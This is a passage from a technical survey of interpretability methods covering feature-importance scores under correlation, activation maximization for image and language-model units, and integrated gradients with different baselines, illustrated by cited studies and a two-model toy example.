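2. For each row, move the feature to the lower and then the upper end of the interval it falls in, leave the other features alone, and record the difference between the two predictions.
3. Average the differences within each interval and add the averages up from the lowest interval to the highest, which gives a curve for the feature's effect.
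4. Report the variance of the curve.

Every query stays close to a real row. For a linear model, the score is βj² times the feature's variance, regardless of the correlation between features. Zhu and Apley's main method follows individual paths instead of one average curve, so it also captures interactions between features. With intervals narrower than 0.1, the simple version gives x1 a score of 0.083 and x2 a score of zero in both model A and model B. These scores identify the right feature in A, but they cannot show that B behaves differently off the diagonal.

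Borgonovo and colleagues tested two ALE-based scores on the ten-feature simulation. One gave values and a ranking far from their conditional standard. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if there were no correlation. They consider this a flaw, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Debeer and Strobl describe a company with two new screening tests for a disease. If it can use only one test, it should choose the one that predicts the disease best by itself. If doctors already use an older test, it should choose the one that adds most to the older test's results. A conditional score suits the second decision. Du and colleagues recommend conditional scores for choosing which features to collect, but not for describing how correlated features share a predictive signal.

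### Testing whether shuffling causes extrapolation

Plain shuffling is cheap, so an analyst may want to know whether it is good enough before paying for another method. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for random forests. It uses the fact that a tree's prediction comes entirely from the training rows in one leaf. If those rows are far from the query, the tree is extrapolating. The test has five steps:

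1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it cannot create unrealistic combinations.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest. For each row, compute the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves, over all trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column instead.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first for each row, and average the differences.
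5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row many times, to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

A low p-value from the last step means shuffling the feature moves rows farther from their supporting data than shuffling an independent column does.

Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated data with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for these two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median for each of the others was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of a random angle. The points then lie on a circle, so the features are strongly dependent, but their correlation is zero and the problem would not show up in a table of correlations. When the correlation was only 0.25, most p-values were above 0.3, and plain shuffling inflated the scores only slightly.

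To check the test's results, Foote and Krizanc assumed that conditional scores were correct and that a plain score was inflated if it was higher. Zhu and Apley's argument suggests that some of the difference may come from conditional scores that are too low. The test doesn't depend on this assumption, because it measures distances, not importance scores. But it can detect only that a forest is extrapolating, not whether the extrapolated predictions are wrong.

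The test fails when there are many features, because distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added. In simulations with 10 to 250 features, the p-values for dependent features rose with the number of features until the test no longer detected the problem. Foote and Krizanc suggest first compressing the features into a few components, each built from a separate small group of features. They used this method to reduce 630 genes in prostate cancer data to seven components. The p-values were lowest for the three components with the largest gaps between plain and conditional scores, but with only 34 patients in the test set, none of the results was conclusive.

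## How activation maximization builds an input for one unit

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, usually starts from random noise and changes every part of the input to make one unit of the network respond more strongly.

### The objective and the loop

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an input x. The search looks for the x that maximizes

a(x) − λ · R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural inputs and λ sets its weight. For an image, the loop has four steps:

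1. Start from random noise or an existing image.
2. Query the network for the unit's activation and its gradient, which gives the effect of brightening each pixel slightly.
3. Change every pixel by a small multiple η of the gradient of the whole objective: x ← x + η · ∂(a − λR)/∂x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds and return the final image.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 as an alternative to searching a data set for the inputs that activate a unit most. Their version put almost no penalty on the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and generated pictures that maximize the score of a class. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the 2009 update rule and notes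 that it generally finds only a local maximum.

For a class output, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) got better pictures by maximizing the logit, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities, than by maximizing the probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the class itself. The unit can also be a direction v in a layer's activation space. For such a direction, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes the alignment between v and the activations, divided by the activations' overall size, so that larger activations alone do not increase the result.

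The main argument for building an input is that a real photograph contains many things besides the one that activates the unit. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. We can't tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. If grass also appears in an image built from scratch to activate the neuron, it probably does.

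### Why the search leaves the training distribution

The objective does not cap the activation at the strongest level that a real image produces. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that synthetic images almost always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as natural ones, even under the usual constraints.

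Without constraints, the result looks like noise that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Noise can work so well because many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in activation. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting each pixel by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, adds 15 to the activation. The change is barely visible, and if the signs vary from pixel to pixel, it looks like fine noise. Real networks are not linear, but adversarial examples exploit a similar effect. Olah and colleagues say the noise probably also comes from layers that skip pixels or pool them together, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the noise.

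Stopping the search early doesn't solve the problem, because an input can produce an ordinary activation and still look unnatural. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the activation matched that of natural images. The resulting pictures had less colour contrast than normal visualizations, but they looked no more natural and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

The final picture shows only that this input strongly activates the unit. Most users want to know what the unit detects in real images, which requires a further assumption about how the network behaves on inputs between the picture and real images. Researchers have added constraints mainly to make this assumption safer.

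### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

A norm penalty, such as the sum of squared pixel values, pulls every pixel towards zero. This makes the queries fainter but does little to make them realistic, because noise and a photograph with the same sum of squares get the same penalty.

Other penalties target the noise directly. Total variation penalizes the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another option is to blur the picture after every step. Both make the queries smoother, but they also suppress real edges, which many units detect. Some researchers instead use a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and preserves most edges.

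With random transformations, the search instead maximizes the average activation over many slightly altered copies of the picture, so a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its advantage. Olah and colleagues pad the picture, shift it by up to 16 pixels, enlarge or shrink it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop it, using new random values at each of 2,560 steps. The queries still don't resemble photographs, but the final picture has to activate the unit from many nearby positions.

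### Searching over frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a frequency (how fine its stripes are), a magnitude (how strong they are) and a phase (where they lie). Olah and colleagues search over these waves instead of pixels. They write the picture as

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where z holds the adjustable numbers for all the waves, w scales up the low frequencies, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, turns the result into pixels. They also adjust the colour channels so that they no longer vary together.

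This change of variables keeps every possible image available and does not move any maximum. It only makes the search build coarse patterns faster than fine ones, which affects the local maximum it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

The approach works poorly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On average, the pictures had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

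Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r is the average magnitude of each wave over a set of real photographs, and φ holds the phases, which the optimization can change. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognize objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes prevents high-frequency noise from building up, and the method needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

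MACO makes every query typical only in the strength of its waves and leaves the arrangement of shapes to the search. Fel and colleagues overstate the effect of this constraint when they write that it keeps the pictures in the space of natural images, because random phases combined with natural magnitudes produce a cloudy texture, not a photograph. MACO's FID, the distance between sets of images used earlier for LIME, was only slightly better than that of the Fourier method: 242 against 258 for a vision transformer, and 313 against 318 for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network.

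Fel and colleagues also removed parts of each method, one after another, to see what each contributed. One part of MACO is a transparency mask, which uses the gradients from the search to hide areas that had little effect on the unit. The table shows the distance, measured inside a network, between a picture and real images of its class.

| Method | Distance from real images | Logit |
|---|---|---|
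| MACO | 572 | 5.1 |
| MACO without the mask | 618 | 5.1 |
| MACO without the mask or crops | 680 | 8.2 |
| MACO without the mask, crops or noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

In both methods, removing the transformations made the pictures less realistic but raised the logit, so the unit does not respond most to the most realistic picture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature the network uses. Such a picture would be informative but score badly on their measures.

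### Searching through a generator

Nguyen and colleagues constrain the search much more tightly. They use a generator network G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code and leaves the generator as it is, maximizing

a(G(y)) − λ · ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005

The gradient passes from the unit through the image and the generator to the code. The method also clips each entry of the code to between zero and three standard deviations, based on the codes of real images. The network being explained therefore receives only images the generator can produce, including the final one.

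The pictures look almost like photographs, but as with counterfactuals made by a generator, the realism may come from the generator rather than the network being explained. A generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may draw grass around every lawn mower, so grass in the picture is not good evidence that the unit responds to grass. Olah and colleagues raise this general objection to generators, as do Fel and colleagues.

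Nguyen and colleagues argue that the global structure in their pictures comes from the network being explained. This claim calls for caution because they picked the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. Their generator was also trained to reconstruct images from the activations of one network, CaffeNet. The pictures were best for CaffeNet and worse for networks with less similar designs. When two networks are compared using the same generator, differences between their pictures could therefore reflect how well each network suits the generator.

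*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a related criticism of newer methods that steer a diffusion model with a text prompt. Turning images into a prompt loses information, and the loss is worse for units inside the network than for its classes. The paper proposes EnergyDPS, which avoids this step, and also warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases.

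### Matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with matching the activations of reference images. These are random photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. VITAL records their activations in several layers, then adjusts a new picture until its activations in each channel have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and takes the squared differences between values of the same rank. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird contributes little to the picture for a beak detector.

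This objective penalizes a picture that repeats the same eye fifty times, because it produces too many high activations. Ordinary maximization would reward that picture. Görgün and colleagues tested class pictures for ResNet50 by checking whether ResNet50 and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, each put them in the intended class.

| Pictures | ResNet50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy |
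|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

ResNet50 misclassifies most pictures built to maximize one of its own classes. This can happen because a search that raises one logit can raise others even more, and Görgün and colleagues found irrelevant features in the pictures that led to unrelated classes. The result also depends heavily on the settings. Fel and colleagues, who used a different version of ResNet and larger pictures, had reported that six other networks correctly classified 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures made for that ResNet.

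Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's pictures easier to label than those of other methods. The improvement comes largely from the reference images. VITAL shows what real images of a class have in common inside the network, so it would miss a pattern that activates the unit strongly but never occurs in the reference images. In this respect it is closer to a search through the data than to the 2009 method.

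### The two-model example

Models A and B show how a constraint can determine the result. Model A returns x1, and model B returns x1 plus any amount by which |x1 − x2| exceeds 0.1. In both cases, the unit is the model's output, both features stay between 0 and 1, and the optimization starts at (0.5, 0.5).

For A, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The search raises x1 to 1, leaves x2 unchanged and ends at (1, 0.5) with an output of 1. The 0.5 is left over from the starting input, so we can't learn anything about A from it. Likewise, areas of an image that don't affect the unit stay as noise. MACO's transparency mask hides such areas, and Görgün and colleagues use a similar mask.

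For B, the search also begins by raising x1. Once x1 passes 0.6, B equals 2·x1 − x2 − 0.1 and its gradient is (2, −1), so the search lowers x2 as it raises x1. It ends at (1, 0) with an output of 1.9, although no training row gives more than 1. The result suggests that B responds to a large x1 with a small x2, which never occur together in the data.

Now add the penalty λ · (x1 − x2)², which keeps the search near the data:

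| Penalty weight λ | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5), output 1 | (1, 0), output 1.9 |
| 1 | (1, 1), output 1 | (1, 0.5), output 1.4 |
| 3 | (1, 1), output 1 | (1, 1), output 1 |

A weight of 3 on the constraint makes both results realistic and identical. Model A doesn't use x2, so the constraint alone raised x2 to 1, supplying half of model A's result and hiding the only difference between the models.

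The result also depends on where the search starts. At (0.1, 0.9), model B's output doesn't change with x1, so a search that starts there without a penalty raises x2 to 1 and stops with an output of 0.9. A user who saw only this result would conclude that B depends on x2. Freiesleben and König note that pictures from activation maximization are extremely sensitive to the starting image.

One picture may show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues build several at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, a single picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included pictures without eyes and with different curves, which pointed to fur texture instead, and real images broadly confirmed this. The added term can also make the pictures differ by introducing unrelated details.

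### Whether the pictures help people predict activations

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict how a unit responds to real photographs. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make pictures for channels of Inception V1, an image network. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

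In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and in 92% with photographs, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

The second experiment tested 80 other channels with 23 participants, 13 of whom had no expertise. With nine images of each kind, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked because they looked interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

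One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly serve to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs, which is a good answer for users who want to know that. But the test doesn't measure whether synthetic images reveal behaviour that no photograph would trigger. It was also easy by design. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

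Fel and colleagues later gave 174 participants a harder task. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which copy would activate a class output more. MACO's pictures helped significantly more than those made with the method of Olah and colleagues, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. The two studies are compatible, because Fel and colleagues used class outputs instead of inner channels, a finer distinction and partly newer networks. Together they show that the benefit of synthetic pictures depends heavily on the method and the task.

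### Whether networks process the pictures like photographs

Even a recognizable synthetic picture may activate a unit through different activations in earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with the class outputs of Inception V1. For each class, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that photographs and the synthetic picture produced in every earlier layer. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

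The similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, photographs of crocodiles resembled the synthetic crocodile no more than they resembled photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third, where the search had produced a high activation for the class. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that separated natural images from images produced during the search with 99.49% accuracy. These queries are therefore out of distribution, and the network mostly processes them differently. The test covered only one network and one visualization method, so it does not show whether pictures from a generator or VITAL would give similar results.

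A clear picture doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Geirhos and colleagues found that 2.3% to 4.4% of the units in three ResNets stay at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set, as do 156 entire channels in ResNet50. Pictures for these silent channels looked no different from pictures for active ones. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading without much effect on its accuracy.

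### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits that hold even if the search works perfectly. Suppose a user knows exactly where a function reaches its highest and lowest values and what those values are. If the user guesses the midpoint of those two values for every other input, the error is never more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of predicting from the two extremes guarantees a smaller error. The user also can't be sure whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

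Different functions can have the same extremes. On inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). A perfect visualization of the extremes would therefore be identical for both, even though at (1, 0) the first returns 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues find that such visualizations allow exact prediction of a function's output only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

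These are worst-case results, so a single badly predicted input is enough to break the guarantee. People can still often guess right, and Borowski and colleagues found that they did so 82% of the time. People's success therefore depends on regularities in real units that the pictures alone can't establish. Geirhos and colleagues found what they call very preliminary evidence of one such regularity. Units were easier for people to interpret if the gradient's direction changed little over the first few steps of the search.

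### Prompts for units in language models

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the search can't move a token slightly in the direction of a gradient. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their objective is

a(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy of the prompt t)

Cross-entropy measures how hard each token is to predict from the ones before it, so λ sets how fluent the prompt has to be. Their algorithm, EPO, works as follows:

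1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate which tokens would most improve the objective at each position, and list the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a token from the list, and run the model on all 256 variants.
4. For each value of λ, keep the variant with the highest objective, and repeat from step 2.

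Over 300 rounds, this amounts to 76,800 prompts. The user gets prompts ranging from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high activations.

Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make "dog" the most likely next token in the language model Pythia-12B. They banned "dog" from the prompts because the search otherwise often repeats it. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 100 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. At a perplexity of 72, the best prompt ended with "can quickly startle a", and the logit for "dog" was 1.58 below the top token's. At 208, a prompt that began with "canine not running" raised the logit for "dog" to 3.24 above that of any other token. At 18,840, this margin increased only to 4.62, and the prompt was mostly incoherent fragments. Thompson and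 colleagues count prompts with a perplexity of up to about 400 as within the training distribution, because ordinary 12-token passages usually fall below that.

The search can find triggers that a data set is unlikely to contain. One neuron responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO found that it also responded to combinations such as "ie example" and to the misspelling "exmaple". But below about half of its highest activation, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so the strongest triggers describe only part of its behaviour. The highest activation EPO found for this neuron also varied widely, from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different random starts.

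Thompson and colleagues also maximized activation along 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the results with the highest-activating passages in 100 million tokens of real text. EPO reached clearly higher activations than real text when its prompts could be gibberish, but slightly lower ones when the prompts had to be fluent. Most of the gain in activation therefore came from using prompts outside the training distribution.

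In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) question whether fluency is needed at all. They study units in the language model Gemma 2 2B that are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which respond to a single theme. Their method builds several prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with token swaps. It keeps the prompts in separate groups so that the search doesn't settle on one poor solution too soon. On 486 units, ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO in 78.6% of cases and than GCG, the simpler gradient-guided search that EPO extends, in 70.4%.

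They then added a fluency penalty to GCG, and larger penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 units from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the scores. Without any penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. This differs from what Nguyen and colleagues found for images, possibly because a single informative word remains readable amid gibberish, whereas noise can hide a shape completely.

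However, the raters saw a description of each unit and real text that activated it before they scored the prompts. Their scores show that people can recognize a known pattern in a disfluent prompt. A user with no real examples would have to discover an unknown pattern, which is harder, and the scores don't show whether people can do that.

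## How integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline

Integrated gradients fixes all its queries in advance, at points on a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained, whereas activation maximization uses the gradient from each query to choose the next one.

### The formula and its queries

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. Write x for the explained input and x′ for the baseline, which stands for the absence of any signal. The attribution of feature i is

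IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the explained input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the way, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's total change. In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, ..., m

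Each point takes one query, which returns the partial derivatives for all features at once. With a black baseline and m = 100, the network receives the photograph at 1% of its brightness, then 2%, and so on up to full brightness. One more query, at the baseline, gives the output f(x′) that the analyst needs to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

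### Why one gradient is not enough

The gradient at the explained input alone can be misleading because a network's output may stop changing once a feature is strong enough, which is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so using it alone gives the only feature an attribution of zero. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

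Image classifiers saturate in a similar way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted Inception V4's output along the path from a black image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose at small values of α and then flattened, and the large gradients were also at small α. Much of the attribution therefore comes from very dark pictures. The method avoids saturation by relying most on queries that are farther from real photographs.

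### Completeness and the other axioms

It is hard to test an attribution against the truth. If an analyst deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and the score drops, the network may simply be reacting to an unnatural picture. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore justified their method by axioms, three of which are central:

- Sensitivity: if the baseline and the explained input differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part, also called dummy, gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on.
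- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The gradient at the input being explained violates sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network's layers, violate implementation invariance.

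Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the path. Then

g′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

The derivation requires f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but it holds even if every point on the path is outside the training distribution. Strange gradients in the middle of the path can change how the method divides the total among the features, but the total depends only on the values of f at the two ends. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to this total and using more steps if they don't. This check detects a poor approximation of the integral but doesn't detect an unrealistic path.

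The same argument works for any smooth path γ from the baseline to the explained input, with the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (γ(α)) · γi′(α) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing showing that such path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, completeness and linearity. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Among fixed paths, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values. This is a reason to prefer the straight line, but it doesn't depend on where the data lie.

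"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also considers averaging over paths that switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its real one, which gives Shapley values. One of its objections is that some of the resulting combinations might be very different from anything seen in training and could cause artifacts. The same objection applies to the blends of baseline and input along the straight line that integrated gradients follows.

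### The two-model example

Model A returns x1, and model B adds any amount by which |x1 − x2| exceeds 0.1. The explained input is (0.8, 0.8).

| Baseline | Path | Attributions for A | Attributions for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | on the data | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (1, 0) | off the data until its end | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.38, −0.72) |

The path from the baseline (0, 0) runs along the diagonal, where both models have the gradient (1, 0). On the path from the baseline (1, 0), the difference between the two features shrinks from 1 to 0. B has the gradient (2, −1) for the first 90% of this path, where the difference is more than 0.1, and (1, 0) for the last 10%. B's average gradient is therefore (1.9, −0.9), and multiplying it by the feature changes of −0.2 and 0.8 gives B's attributions. They add up to −1.1, which equals B's output of 0.8 at the explained input minus its output of 1.9 at the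 baseline.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions only for models that agree on every possible input. The two models here agree only on inputs that can occur, so the axiom allows their attributions to differ.

An unrealistic path can also distort the attributions even when both of its endpoints are realistic. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0), first raises x1 to 0.8 and then raises x2 to 0.8. Model A's attributions are still (0.8, 0), but model B's become (1.5, −0.7). Both pairs add up to 0.8, so a completeness check would not detect the change.

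### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the prediction itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition. An adversarial image can also score zero for a class, but its peculiarities would then show up in the attributions.

A black baseline has a blind spot. If a pixel is black in the photograph, xi − x′i is zero and so is its attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues show that the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the prediction "killer whale". They describe a similar problem with medical data, where a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would get no credit if the baseline were also zero. Any constant colour causes the same problem, so researchers have tried several alternatives:

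| Baseline | What it improves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest valid value for every pixel | No pixel matches its baseline | The baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred photograph | Removes detail without choosing a colour | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | No colour is always ignored | Some pixels match by chance, and noise adds structure of its own |
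| Mean of the data | Every feature has a typical value | The combination may be impossible, and average values get no credit |
| Rows from the training data | Every baseline is realistic | The analyst has to average over many baselines |

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) give an example of the problem with noise. When they used a random baseline for a photograph of a starfish, integrated gradients highlighted areas outside the starfish. They attribute this to features that the noise created.

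Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, uses training rows as baselines. It draws both the baseline and the position on the path at random, and averages

(xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

over many draws. The attributions add up to the explained input's output minus the average output over the data. Because each baseline is a whole row, its features belong together, which marginal sampling would not guarantee.

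In the two-model example, the baselines are points (u, u) on the diagonal. Each gives attributions of (0.8 − u, 0), so the average is (0.3, 0) for both models. Every query stays on the data because the data lie on a straight line. Photographs do not, so even when expected gradients uses realistic photographs as baselines, the blends along the path are still unrealistic.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on images of handwritten digits, after encoding the right answer in the brightness of each image's top left corner. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector highlighted the digit. This is good evidence that expected gradients can find an unexpected cue, at least when the cue is this strong.

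Sturmfels and colleagues' comparison of baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was less conclusive. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with mean or blurred values and measured how fast the output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test also used blurring. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about the same, only slightly better than a random ranking. They did not pick a winner, and point out that both the tests and the method use images from outside the training distribution.

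The best baseline also depends on the task. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) scored integrated gradients by how well it ranked pixels inside human-marked regions above pixels outside them, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging the results from two random baselines, instead of using a black one, raised the score from 0.655 to 0.689 for an ImageNet network but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 for a network that detects eye disease in retina images. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes expected gradients for often overcrediting irrelevant background. *IG2* (2024) notes that there is no consensus on the best baseline.

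*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes its baselines from the straight line itself and averages the resulting attributions. This is equivalent to following the original path once with weights that rise from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the explained input, so the queries farthest from the explained input count least. If the baselines are evenly spread, a gradient at position α gets the weight α. However, the attributions no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′), but to f(x) minus the average output along the path, which may depend on unrealistic blends. For model B with the original baseline (1, 0), this changes the attribution of x2 from −0.72 to −0.32, still far from zero.

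### Guiding the path by the model

Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute much of the noise in image attributions to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight line. Their method, Guided IG, chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and query the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, select the 10% with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute terms.
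3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the photograph.
4. Repeat until the whole photograph is in place.

Since such a path can stray far from the straight line, they also test a version that has to pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on that line. One reason they give is that a path near the line is less likely to cross areas too far out of distribution.

Guided IG avoids regions where the network's output is steep, but these are not necessarily regions without data. Halfway along the path, some pixels may have their final values while others are still black, and such a picture may be no more realistic than a dark photograph. For model B with baseline (1, 0), the method moves x2 first because its partial derivative, −1, is smaller in magnitude than that of x1, which is 2. The attributions change from (−0.38, −0.72) to (−0.3, −0.8). The total is still −1.1, and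 x2, which has no effect on real rows, gets even more of it.

In one test, Kapishnikov and colleagues joined three paths into a loop from a photograph through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero, because every loop has a reverse loop that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops, the squared error of Guided IG was between a fifth and just over a quarter of that of integrated gradients, depending on the network. The test shows that Guided IG is less noisy, but not that its attributions are right for real photographs.

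They also measured agreement with human annotations, using a black baseline where the method needs one:

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG without anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

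Without anchors, Guided IG scored highest of these methods on ordinary photographs but lower than the edge detector on retina images. With 20 anchors, it did well on all three data sets. The edge detector does not use the network, yet it scored higher than integrated gradients on Open Images, so a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

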